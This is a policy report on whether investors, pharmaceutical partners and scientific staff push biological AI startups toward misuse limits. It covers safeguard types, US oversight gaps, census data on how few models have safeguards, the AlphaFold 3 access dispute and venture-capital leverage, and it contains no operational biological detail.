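# Do investors, pharmaceutical partners and scientific staff push biological AI startups toward biosecurity limits?

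## Biological AI companies and the limits they place on misuse

A biological AI model is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Researchers use these models to look for new drugs, enzymes and gene therapies. Many of the models come from universities. Others come from biological AI startups, which are privately funded companies whose main asset is one or more such models or AI-run laboratories. A model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone design a toxin, so each company has to decide how difficult to make misuse. Few laws dictate that decision. A company's investors, pharmaceutical partners and scientists may have the most influence over it, because the company cannot do without them.

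### What the models do, and how someone could misuse them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into and therefore what the protein does. Researchers at Meta trained ESM-2, a model released in 2022, to predict amino acids that had been hidden in millions of protein sequences. Other researchers then adapt ("fine-tune") the model with a smaller set of data, for instance to predict the effect of a mutation. ESM-2 is the most common base model in the field, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a census from February 2026, lists 58 models built on it. With protein design tools, the user names a site on a target protein, and the tool proposes an amino-acid sequence that should fold into a new protein that binds there.

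Evo 2 does for DNA roughly what ESM-2 does for proteins. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, trained it to predict the next letter in genomes from across the tree of life. It has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which puts it among the largest models specific to biology. Users can use it to estimate how damaging a mutation is likely to be or to write new DNA. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, it can also make predictions purely from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers had assumed depends on properties of human language.

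In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues matched the kinds of laboratory research that the US government already treated as risky with capabilities a model might have, such as designing a more toxic molecule. They gave priority to capabilities that could help create a transmissible pathogen, because such a pathogen, unlike a toxin, spreads by itself. When they wrote in 2025, researchers had fully demonstrated and validated only one capability on their list, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

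Researchers disagree about how much danger the models add. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies then available and judged them early-stage, often speculative and limited in method. More recently, Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, still listed poor data, the complexity of biology and the models' inability to extrapolate beyond their training data as significant constraints. But Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites a finding from the expert report of the same name that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential.

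A design is only a file, so someone still has to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work. Synthesis screening applies at this stage, checking DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. AI worsens a weakness in this screening. Yassif, Teran and Palmer point out in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that a screen based on similarity to known harmful sequences could easily miss a protein that resembles nothing in nature.

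Biosafety is the prevention of accidents, such as a pathogen escaping or a laboratory worker being exposed to one, while biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse of biological materials, knowledge or tools. The official definitions in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) make much the same distinction. The two overlap in practice. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that better biosafety would also prevent some misuse, because outsiders can get dangerous materials from lax laboratories. Research or a tool is dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. One example is a program that designs proteins to bind to human receptors.

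### What a developer can do, and what it costs

A misuse limit is a step a developer takes to make its model harder to use for deliberate harm. Some of these steps cost much more than others.

In data exclusion, the developer removes hazardous sequences, such as those of viruses that infect humans, before training so that the model performs badly on them. The Arc Institute did this for Evo 2, and the startup EvolutionaryScale did it for the open version of its protein model ESM3. Deleting the data costs little, but a model that handles human viruses badly is less useful to a customer who makes vaccines or antivirals. The protection also weakens if the developer publicly releases the model's weights, which are its learned parameters. Epoch AI notes that someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing kind of data and recover the capability.

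Pre-release evaluation means testing whether a model can do something dangerous before outsiders get it. Testers can ask a chatbot questions, but they have to use computational tasks to test a protein or genome model. For Evo 2, they repurposed ProteinGym, an existing performance benchmark. These tasks can't give a firm answer, because someone has to make a designed sequence and try it in the laboratory to learn whether it works, and trying a dangerous design is itself a biosafety hazard. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure the worrying skill without the accident risk. A startup that takes evaluation seriously probably has to pay for laboratory work, hire specialists it would not otherwise need, and launch later.

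Under managed access, only approved or identified users can run the model, usually on the developer's servers. OpenAI has such a programme for its GPT-Rosalind model, and Anthropic has one for Claude Science. The developer has to run the servers and check the users, though a startup that already sells its model as an online service has much of this expense anyway. The developer also gives up some of the attention that a free download brings. Restrictions burden honest scientists too. Interviews for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggest that the safeguards on language models often get in the way of harmless work.

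A developer that hosts its own model can also screen requests. Yassif and colleagues describe an early version of such a screen, which NTI built for tools that design binding proteins. The program checks the target protein that the user enters rather than the resulting design, which is easier because the targets are known proteins, whereas the designs may be entirely new. It converts the target into the numerical representation that a protein language model uses, which captures some information about the protein's function, and flags targets that could be harmful. The list of harmful targets has to be kept up to date, and false alarms delay paying customers.

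Finally, the company can decline to release the model. Nobody outside the company can then misuse it unless they steal it. A company that sells access would give up its whole business this way, but one that uses its model only to find its own drugs would lose almost no sales. It may lose some scientific standing, since academic norms and incentives favor open release of code and weights.

### Why conditions on federal grants miss these companies

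The US oversees risky biology largely through the conditions that laboratories accept when they take federal grants. No overarching federal law backed by penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins. It does not cover a company that holds model weights but no pathogens.

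The policy that the U.S. government issued on 20 July 2026 to replace its 2024 dual-use policy keeps this design. It applies to researchers and institutions that receive federal life-sciences funds, and violators can lose access to those funds for up to five years. Institutions without such funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Companies count as institutions, so a startup that accepts even one federal life-sciences grant has to check all of its life-sciences research against the policy.

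Even then, the policy would barely affect model-building. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of models to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the designed agent. The White House chose instead to have an interagency group monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A startup that is funded by venture capital and only trains models therefore falls outside the policy because of both its funding and its work. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping dangerous research at all US entities would require further legislation.

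A US executive order of October 2023 applied directly to private developers, requiring them to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ computing operations. Developers have since trained models above that threshold, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Pannu and colleagues recount.

Synthesis screening has the same gap. A policy of 5 November 2026, due to take full effect in October 2027, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides and verify their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that privately funded laboratories and companies are free to buy elsewhere. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close the gap, but neither had passed when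 NTI wrote in mid-November.

### How many developers adopt limits

The fullest count of what developers do to limit misuse is the Epoch AI census, which David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain published on 20 February 2026. The grant-maker Sentinel Bio commissioned it. The team searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv for papers on models in nine categories, from protein engineering to AI research agents, released since September 2024, and found roughly 34,000 candidates. One language model removed irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Another extracted details of each remaining model, including its misuse limits, which Epoch AI calls "safeguards".

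The resulting database covers 1,196 models. Staff annotated 72 notable ones by hand and used AI assistance for the other 1,124, but they also checked by hand every entry with a reported safeguard. The database should therefore contain few false safeguards, but it may omit some real ones. Developers who only discussed misuse in their paper, or judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, were not counted as having a safeguard unless they had also taken some action against misuse.

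By that standard, 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models, general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 that the team included alongside specialised models. Of the frontier language models, 95% have a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of all the other models. Epoch AI gives these results as percentages, so the counts below are approximate, derived by finding whole numbers that fit all the published percentages.

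| Models with a documented safeguard | Published share | Derived count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 3.2% | 38 of 1,196 |
| Frontier language models | 95% | 21 of 22 |
| of which: filtering while the model is in use | 95% | 20 of 21 |
| of which: access restrictions | 62% | 13 of 21 |
| All other models | 1.4% | 17 of 1,174 |
| of which: safety techniques applied after training | 65% | 11 of 17 |
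| of which: filtered training data | 35% | 6 of 17 |
| of which: filtering while the model is in use | 6% | 1 of 17 |

(A model can have more than one safeguard, so the rows overlap.)

Testing is about as rare. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for about 30 models (2.5%) and a risk-related evaluation for about 28 (2.3%). Excluding frontier language models leaves about 12 and 9, including Evo 2. An earlier Epoch AI count gave a similar result. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of about 360 models had safeguards. The two sets of models are too different for the small gap between the results to show a trend.

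The count of seventeen may overstate how often builders of protein and genome models set limits. The 1,174 models include AI research agents, some of them built around a commercial language model, and training a system to refuse requests makes more sense for those agents than for a model that outputs a string of amino acids. The clearest cases of limits on biological models themselves are the about six models with filtered training data.

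A more basic problem is that the census covers startups poorly. Universities produced the vast majority of the models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. It searched for models through papers, so it will usually miss a company that publishes nothing, even though keeping a model in-house is the strictest limit of all. It also left out papers it would have had to buy individually, about 165 by subtraction. When a startup does appear, the census may not count its access controls as a safeguard. About 45 models (3.8%) are available only through a programming interface, typically with some control over who uses it, but the census counts only 38 models with any safeguard, so it must count at least a few of the interface-only models as having none.

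Epoch AI also did not assess whether the documented safeguards worked. Evidence from general-purpose models suggests that effectiveness varies widely. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 of these models. Their refusal rates for dangerous biological queries ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The 1.4% figure mostly describes published academic models, so it does not measure the rate among startups, which could be higher or lower.

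Federal conditions mostly don't reach startups, so a startup's choices depend on its founders and on the people who supply what it needs. Venture investors fund computing and laboratories before there is anything to sell. Pharmaceutical partners provide revenue. In April 2026, for example, the protein-design company Profluent signed a deal with the drug maker Eli Lilly that includes $2.25 billion in milestone payments, due only if the work reaches agreed goals, according to *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026). Scientists trained in academic biology do the skilled work, from choosing the training data to testing the designs in the lab.

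## What counts as pressure, and how to tell it from other causes of restraint

A startup can depend heavily on its investors, drug-company partners and scientists without any of them raising misuse. It can also limit its model for reasons unrelated to any of them. Outsiders usually see only the limit and have to infer the cause from other evidence.

Stakeholder pressure is a demand for a misuse limit from someone who controls something the company needs and makes it depend on the limit. To apply it, a person or organisation must:

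- want the limit
- control something the company needs, such as money, data or skilled work
- make that thing conditional on the limit
- be able to see whether the company keeps the limit.

### How pressure fails when a condition is missing

Some stakeholders have plenty of leverage but no interest in preventing misuse. Isomorphic Labs is a London drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of its AI lab, Google DeepMind. In January 2024 it announced deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis jointly worth nearly $3 billion, according to Drug Discovery and Development (2024). Partners that large could probably win many concessions, but if they care only about the price and who owns the resulting drugs, they will not raise the issue of misuse.

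Advocacy groups, by contrast, tend to want limits but lack leverage over startups. NTI wants developers to adopt safeguards such as its screen for protein-design tools, but a startup that ignores NTI loses no funding, customers or staff.

The editors of *Nature* had leverage over Google DeepMind in 2024 and did not use it. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack, a reviewer of the paper on DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 model, asked repeatedly for the code. The journal normally expects authors to share code, and its editors could have refused to publish without it, but they published the paper anyway. Dunbrack wanted more openness rather than a misuse limit, but an investor who recommends safeguards and then invests regardless also has leverage and does not use it.

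Finally, suppose an investor funds a startup on the condition that it leave human virus data out of its model's training set. If the startup's engineers put that data back a year later to improve a vaccine product, the investor will not find out unless it can inspect the data or test the model.

A demand can meet all four conditions and still fail, because a startup with several offers can choose a less demanding investor. Pressure can also work without anyone stating it. A founder might exclude viral data because they expect a particular investor to refuse to invest otherwise. That counts as pressure if the founder is right about the investor, but it leaves almost no record.

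### Other reasons a company might hold back

The simplest alternative to pressure is that the founders wanted the limit all along. Google DeepMind began exploring how its work might affect biosecurity in 2020, when few people discussed the subject, according to *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024). If the company's own account is right, its interest came before most of the outside attention. This cause is especially easy to confuse with pressure at startups, because founders who worry about misuse may choose investors who share the worry. A limit that a company adopted before it took outside money probably came from the founders.

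Commercial secrecy can restrict access just as tightly. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold 3 for drug discovery, and kept it to itself. The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal how the system works, as Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports. The secrecy has some security value whatever the motive, but it lasts only while it is profitable. If selling access became more profitable, the commercial motive would give Isomorphic no reason to check what buyers wanted the model for.

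A company may also limit itself because it expects regulation and wants to prepare for the rules or influence them. Griffin and colleagues mention the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and the executive order that followed. In July 2026 Google launched a biosecurity programme in the same week that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded system of AI regulation answerable to the US government. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) noted that the programme and the proposal fitted together. Such restraint should weaken when regulation becomes less likely, so a company that dropped its limits soon after the executive order was revoked in January 2025 was probably responding to the government.

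Reputation is harder to separate from pressure, because investors and potential recruits are among the people a company wants to impress. Unlike pressure, it can lead a company to adopt limits that nobody in particular has asked for. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups, and presents IsoDDE as a tool for designing medical countermeasures. Isomorphic had closed the model five months earlier, so the programme cannot explain the original secrecy. A wish for prestige can also favour openness. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and reportedly caused friction inside the company, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. One sign of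 a reputational motive is that a company keeps the limits it has advertised but neglects those that outsiders cannot see.

These causes can combine. For instance, an investor may demand a limit because they expect a law. That is still pressure, though it may end if the bill fails.

### Exit, voice and who gets managers' attention

Two older theories help with parts of this problem. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that members or customers respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can choose "exit", which means quitting or switching to a competitor, or "voice", which means agitating for change from within.

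Scientific staff have the most influence when they complain and managers believe they could leave. A scientist who complains about a missing safeguard but would never resign tells managers what to change without giving them much reason to do it. If a scientist resigns without explanation, the company loses an employee, but managers may not know what would have prevented the resignation. The scientist also can no longer see whether the company improves.

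In a later essay also called *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled assuming that exit generally requires no sacrifice unless loyalty holds someone back, whereas voice takes time and effort. That assumption fits shoppers better than employees, who may forfeit shares by leaving. Exit is also easier for outsiders to observe than voice, but harder to interpret. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's book, notes that departures can signal dissatisfaction. But when John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold 2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, the move did not reveal his views on misuse limits.

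Hirschman's theory does not explain which complaints managers will take seriously. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposed that this depends on three attributes. Power is the ability to get the company to do something it otherwise would not, legitimacy is how proper the claim seems, and urgency is how badly the claim needs a quick response. The paper predicted that managers would give low priority, or "salience", to stakeholders with one attribute, moderate priority to those with two, and high priority to those with all three.

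Urgency is the useful addition here because a startup's lead investor has power and a legitimate interest in how the company runs, but a request about misuse can usually wait. It becomes urgent just before a funding round closes, or after an accident at another company. Salience cannot establish pressure for a misuse limit, because it covers attention to any demand, and a highly salient investor may be demanding a faster release.

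### AlphaFold 3: safety or commerce?

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. Its predecessor had been open, but the companies withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights. Researchers could use a free server for non-commercial work, at first limited to ten predictions a day. The server offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

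Griffin and colleagues describe the companies' internal safety assessment, a review by a company safety council, and consultations with more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. They compared the model with existing resources, including a public archive of about 200,000 structures that contains proteins from pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 could "be safely released" and did not materially raise risk compared with other readily available prediction tools. Jumper likewise said that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risk (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*). The companies did block a small number of viral proteins on the server, as a trial of screening for more powerful future models.

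None of this explains why they withheld the weights. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, gave a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. Johnson (2024) quotes him in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* and found no statement in which DeepMind named biosecurity as the reason for limiting access. Johnson had signed the researchers' protest letter and was not neutral, but the launch-day biosecurity statement does not give that reason either. The suggestion of a biosecurity reason came from *Nature*, whose editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among many other factors, when it decides whether authors must share code. She was describing general practice and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case.

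Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that scientists could not check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims and that turning the published outline of the algorithm into working code would take months. After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic staff announced that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. The release came in November, according to an update to Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024).

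The terms of that release help separate the two explanations. Academics apply for the weights through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, which also lists the main rules.

| | Expected if safety was the main reason | Expected if commerce was the main reason | What Google did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can get the weights | Anyone who passes a safety check, including drug companies | Academics but not drug companies | Non-commercial organisations only, at Google's discretion |
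| Main banned uses | Work on dangerous agents | Uses that compete with Isomorphic | Commercial use, and training similar models on the output |
| What applicants must first supply | Planned experiments and safety arrangements | Proof of a non-commercial employer | Name, contact details, country and non-commercial employer |
| Response to the protest | No release without new evidence about risk | Release on terms that protect Isomorphic | A promise within days, then release with a ban on commercial use |

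The terms fit the commercial explanation better. Google also aims to answer applications within two or three business days, which is enough time to confirm an applicant's employer but probably not to assess a research plan. By contrast, the *Acceptable Use Policy* of Biohub, a nonprofit that offers biological AI models, bars users from activities that would violate biosafety or biosecurity standards and from trying to get around safety controls.

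Some of Google's terms would serve either a commercial or a biosecurity purpose. Users may not share the weights outside their organisation, and each copy contains a unique identifier. Google could use the identifier to trace a leaked copy, whether it went to a competitor or to someone planning an attack. An investor who wanted to verify that a startup was keeping to a misuse limit would need a comparable way to check.

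Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repository now offers the code under a licence that permits commercial use, although the request form still names an older, non-commercial one. The weights remain restricted. The new licence does little to show whether DeepMind is trying to limit competition or prevent misuse, because the weights are the most important part of the model for both competitors and people who want to misuse it.

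DeepMind had cited safety before. In 2023 it published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that assesses genetic mutations, but withheld the weights to prevent potentially unsafe uses. It did not give this reason for restricting AlphaFold 3, which is evidence against the safety explanation. However, some researchers doubted the AlphaMissense explanation too, according to Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*. Safety probably explains the block on viral proteins, and commercial interests probably explain most of the other restrictions.

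The clearest outside influence in this case favoured openness. The researchers wanted the weights and would know whether DeepMind released them. They also had some influence over the model's scientific standing, since they decide which tools to use and cite. But their letter did not threaten to withhold anything, so it would not meet this report's definition of pressure even if the definition covered pushes toward openness. DeepMind's promise may not have been purely a response to the letter, either, as DeepMind and Isomorphic staff said they were already working on the release. The restriction on companies soon mattered less. In October 2025 a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University launched OpenFold3, a reconstruction that anyone can use commercially, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

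### Evidence that would identify pressure

Public biosecurity statements are a poor guide to why developers show restraint. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) catalogues such statements and credits AlphaFold 3's developers with acknowledging the risk, engaging experts, evaluating the model and consulting the community. Such a list doesn't show who asked for these steps.

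A contract would be much better evidence. If an investment agreement lets the investor inspect the startup and withhold the next payment when it releases its model weights, that document alone is almost enough to show pressure. The remaining doubt is whether the investor wanted the clause or copied it from a template. Private companies rarely publish these agreements. Listed drug makers sometimes have to file important ones with regulators, but they can often black out sensitive terms.

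Board minutes could show who proposed a limit and whether the founders resisted. Resistance is particularly informative because it shows that the founders didn't already want the limit. Minutes usually become public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

Dates are easier to get, and they can rule out an investor's demand as the cause of a limit that came before it. A limit that appears shortly after the demand is some evidence that the demand caused it, but timing proves little when the company says it was already planning the change, as happened with the AlphaFold 3 promise.

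Testimony from founders, investors and former staff can fill some of the gaps. It deserves more weight when it is unflattering to the speaker. Kohli's commercial explanation is fairly credible because citing biosecurity would have sounded better to the scientists who were complaining.

Researchers could also compare similar startups with different backers. But if startups with biosecurity-minded investors set more limits, the investors may have picked founders who already planned to set them. A company that gained a new investor while keeping the same founders and product would give clearer evidence. If it then adopted a limit its founders had previously rejected, the investor would be the most likely cause.

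## Why venture investors might demand misuse limits, and how often they do

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes, endowments and wealthy people and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It makes money when one of those companies lists on the stock market or a larger company buys it. A biological AI startup may need several rounds of investment before it earns any revenue, so its investors get several chances to ask for a misuse limit.

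### What an investor can do, from the first meeting to the last round

Suppose a startup plans to build a protein-design model, and an investor wants the company to leave human viruses out of the training data and keep the weights private.

An investor can start by asking about misuse during due diligence, the checks it makes before committing money. Asking takes little effort, and founders answer carefully while they are seeking investment. But a founder who promises to "look into it" has not agreed to anything, and an investor who knows little biology may not recognise a poor answer. *Synthetic Biology Industry Practices and Opportunities for Biosecurity* (Carter and DiEuliis, 2019) reported that much of the previous decade's growth in funding had come from investors who traditionally backed information technology and had limited experience of biotechnology.

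If the answers satisfy the investor, the investor offers a term sheet, which summarizes the price and main conditions. It can make data exclusion a condition of closing, so the startup gets no money until it agrees. The investor probably has the most leverage at this stage, unless the startup has a better offer. Investors have less leverage when money is plentiful. Fortune's *3 Term Sheet Terms to Avoid in Your Next Funding Round* (2016) describes how they softened their conditions between 2009 and 2015 to get into promising deals.

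The full contracts can turn the condition into a lasting promise. Many US deals start from model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. One of these is the investors' rights agreement, which Carolyn Glynn, a lawyer at Nixon Peabody, calls a cornerstone of venture financing. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* lists model clauses for this agreement on harassment, diversity and the bribery of foreign officials. A promise to exclude viral data could be written as a similar clause. It would be hard to enforce, because an investor that sues its own company damages its own investment.

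Staged payments give the investor an easier remedy. The investor pays part of the money at the start and the rest in "tranches" as the company reaches agreed milestones. These are normally scientific or commercial, but one could be a satisfactory report from an outside evaluator. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now include provisions for such deals, and an earlier update, described on JD Supra, dealt specifically with milestone payments for life-science companies.

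Most startups still get their money all at once. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* calls staged funding a significant change from the standard approach and warns founders to settle in advance who decides whether they have reached a milestone. That would be hard with a milestone as vague as "adequate safeguards". Not receiving an installment can also cripple a company, so the model documents offer fallbacks such as partial funding, an extension or renegotiation, according to Mondaq. These fallbacks make staged funding safer for founders but weaken investors' threat to withhold money.

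A board seat is most useful for decisions that a company cannot reverse, such as releasing its model's weights. The investor's director should hear about the plan before the public does and can object. One vote may not be enough to stop it, but investors can negotiate a list of decisions that need their director's approval, which could include releasing weights. A guide to term sheets hosted by MIT has a standard heading for such lists. The director must still act in the company's interests, which may favour release.

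Information rights usually give investors financial statements and budgets. An investor would have to negotiate a separate right of inspection to check that a startup keeps viral data out of its training set.

Finally, investors can refuse follow-on funding. A startup that is running out of cash needs its existing investors to put in more, and new investors may read a refusal as a sign that something is wrong. An existing investor therefore has a lot of power over a company with six months of money left, but very little over one with paying customers. The refusal may also come too late, because withholding a second round won't recover model weights that the startup published after the first.

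### The argument from self-interest

People who want investors to use these powers usually appeal to the investors' own interests. Their argument has four steps:

1. A biological incident can destroy much of a company's value.
2. Precautions cost little if the company takes them early.
3. Investors can require them, as they already require other precautions.
4. Investors who care only about returns therefore have enough reason to do so.

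Douglas Friedman made an early version of the argument in "One Percent", a paper published as NTI's *Instituting Biosecurity Investment* (2018). He proposed that companies set aside 1% of early-stage investment for biosecurity, using a percentage so that the spending would grow with the company. He admitted that the right percentage was hard to determine, and worked out what 1% might buy at each stage.

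| Investment | 1% for biosecurity | What it might pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 | $2,500 | A high-level plan and a few hours with a consultant |
| $2.5 million | $25,000 | More consulting or staff time, or early work on a tool such as product screening |
| $20–50 million | $200,000–500,000 | A dedicated employee, or a small share of all staff's time |
| $100 million or more | $1 million or more | Depends on the company, and some could reduce the percentage |

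Investors put roughly $480 million into 38 early-stage synthetic biology deals in 2017, so the rule would have raised nearly $5 million that year.

These figures are good evidence that planning is cheap, but weaker evidence about misuse limits. A consultant's advice to exclude viral data might cost $2,500, but that figure leaves out any lost sales to vaccine makers. A startup could also spend its whole 1% on a plan and still release its weights.

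Friedman was writing about biotechnology in general, where a company's laboratories and customer list tend to grow with its funding. The danger of an AI model may not grow with funding in the same way. Air Street Press, the newsletter of the venture firm Air Street Capital, points out that biological models can be very capable while using far less computing power than large language models. A startup with $250,000 might therefore need as much scrutiny as one with $50 million, which is more than $2,500 would buy.

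The best-supported step is that investors can require precautions. Friedman noted that investors almost universally expect a cybersecurity plan, and that many give new companies a ready-made one. Cybersecurity is an imperfect comparison, though, because it protects the company's own data and inventions, so the investor gets most of the benefit, while a misuse limit mainly protects people who have no shares in the company.

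### Do incidents cost investors money?

Aparupa Sengupta and Helia Samani of NTI put more weight on the financial risk in ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*. They argue that an incident can bring investigations, lawsuits and lasting damage to a company's reputation, and that the company's funders come under scrutiny too. The article is undated but probably appeared in the second half of 2025, since it cites investment totals for 2024 and a "late-June" World Health Organization assessment of the origins of COVID-19.

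In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled live anthrax samples, which led to a national review of laboratory safety. In Reedley, California, investigators found a company storing pathogens without permits, and federal indictments followed. EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, had its funding suspended and faced several investigations, although nobody had conclusively linked its projects to the COVID-19 pandemic.

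The EcoHealth case supports the claim that an organisation can suffer badly without proof that it caused harm. But the examples concern accidents, poor laboratory practice and weak oversight. None of them involves a venture investor losing its stake because a customer misused a portfolio company's product. The claim that misuse of biological AI models will cost investors money is still a prediction.

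Sengupta and Samani also warn of legal exposure and cite *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Shareholders had sued the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company, over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for checking whether their company is obeying the law.

*Caremark* concerns the duties of directors, which a fund does not take on just by owning shares. Sengupta and Samani concede that investors "may not be liable by default". The case matters most to a partner of the fund who sits on the startup's board and is therefore a director. It gives even that partner little reason to demand a misuse limit, because the duty centres on compliance with the law, and almost no law requires a developer to limit a biological AI model. Claims of this kind also belong to the company, with shareholders usually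 suing on its behalf, so victims outside the company could not use *Caremark* to recover their own losses.

The case would matter more if Congress or a state required safeguards on these models, because a director who then ignored the law would face a recognisable *Caremark* problem. Insurance might have an effect sooner. Legal experts warn in the ImpactAlpha article that neglecting biosafety could affect access to directors' and officers' insurance. Few people will join a board without it.

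### When a safeguard pays for itself

Some invented numbers help to show what the argument requires. Suppose an investor's stake in a startup is worth $10 million, a safeguard costs $25,000, and the investor bears the whole cost. Suppose also that a serious misuse incident would make the stake worthless. If *p* is the amount by which the safeguard reduces the chance of that loss, the investor breaks even when

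*p* × $10,000,000 = $25,000, so *p* = 0.25%.

To break even, the safeguard has to prevent a total loss in one out of every 400 such investments (0.25%). That threshold seems low, and it is lower still if other shareholders bear part of the cost. But if the investor thinks the chance of a ruinous incident is only 0.1%, even a perfect safeguard at this price loses money. Nobody has good data on the true figure, so an investor who doubts that attackers will use these models can reasonably decline.

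Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way.

| What the calculation includes | Reduction in the chance of an incident needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| The $10 million stake and the $25,000 safeguard | 0.25% |
| The same, plus a slightly lower chance that the startup succeeds | 1.25% |
| The original example, plus $15 million of losses on the fund's other holdings | 0.1% |
| The original example, plus $1 billion of harm to outsiders | about 0.0025% |

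The last row illustrates the most serious objection to the argument. Most of the harm from a misused pathogen or toxin would fall on people who have nothing to do with the startup. The investor cannot lose more than its stake, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. In this example, a safeguard that reduces the risk by 0.01% costs $25,000 and prevents about $100,000 of expected harm to society, but it is worth only $1,000 to the investor.

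Investors with many biotechnology holdings have more reason to demand safeguards. Several of the people Carter and DiEuliis consulted worried that one high-profile misuse would turn the public against the whole industry and bring new restrictions. If the fund also owned $300 million of other biotechnology shares and the backlash cut their value by 5%, it would lose another $15 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%. However, a fund that demands safeguards bears the cost while its competitors share the benefit, so each fund is tempted to let others pay. Some shareholders do act on harm to outsiders, as campaigns over other products show, but that takes a motive beyond the return on one company.

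Venture funds rely on a few big successes to pay for the many investments that return little, so a safeguard that lowers a company's chance of success can cost them far more than its price. Suppose the $10 million stake is a 10% chance of $100 million and a 90% chance of nothing. If the safeguard delays the product and cuts the chance of success from 10% to 9.9%, the delay costs the investor $100,000 on average, four times the price of the safeguard, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. An investor might still want to protect a product once it takes off, because a successful model has the most users and so the most opportunities for misuse, which makes an incident likeliest at the company that matters most to the fund. That is a good reason to add protection at that stage, but it does little to justify delaying a first release.

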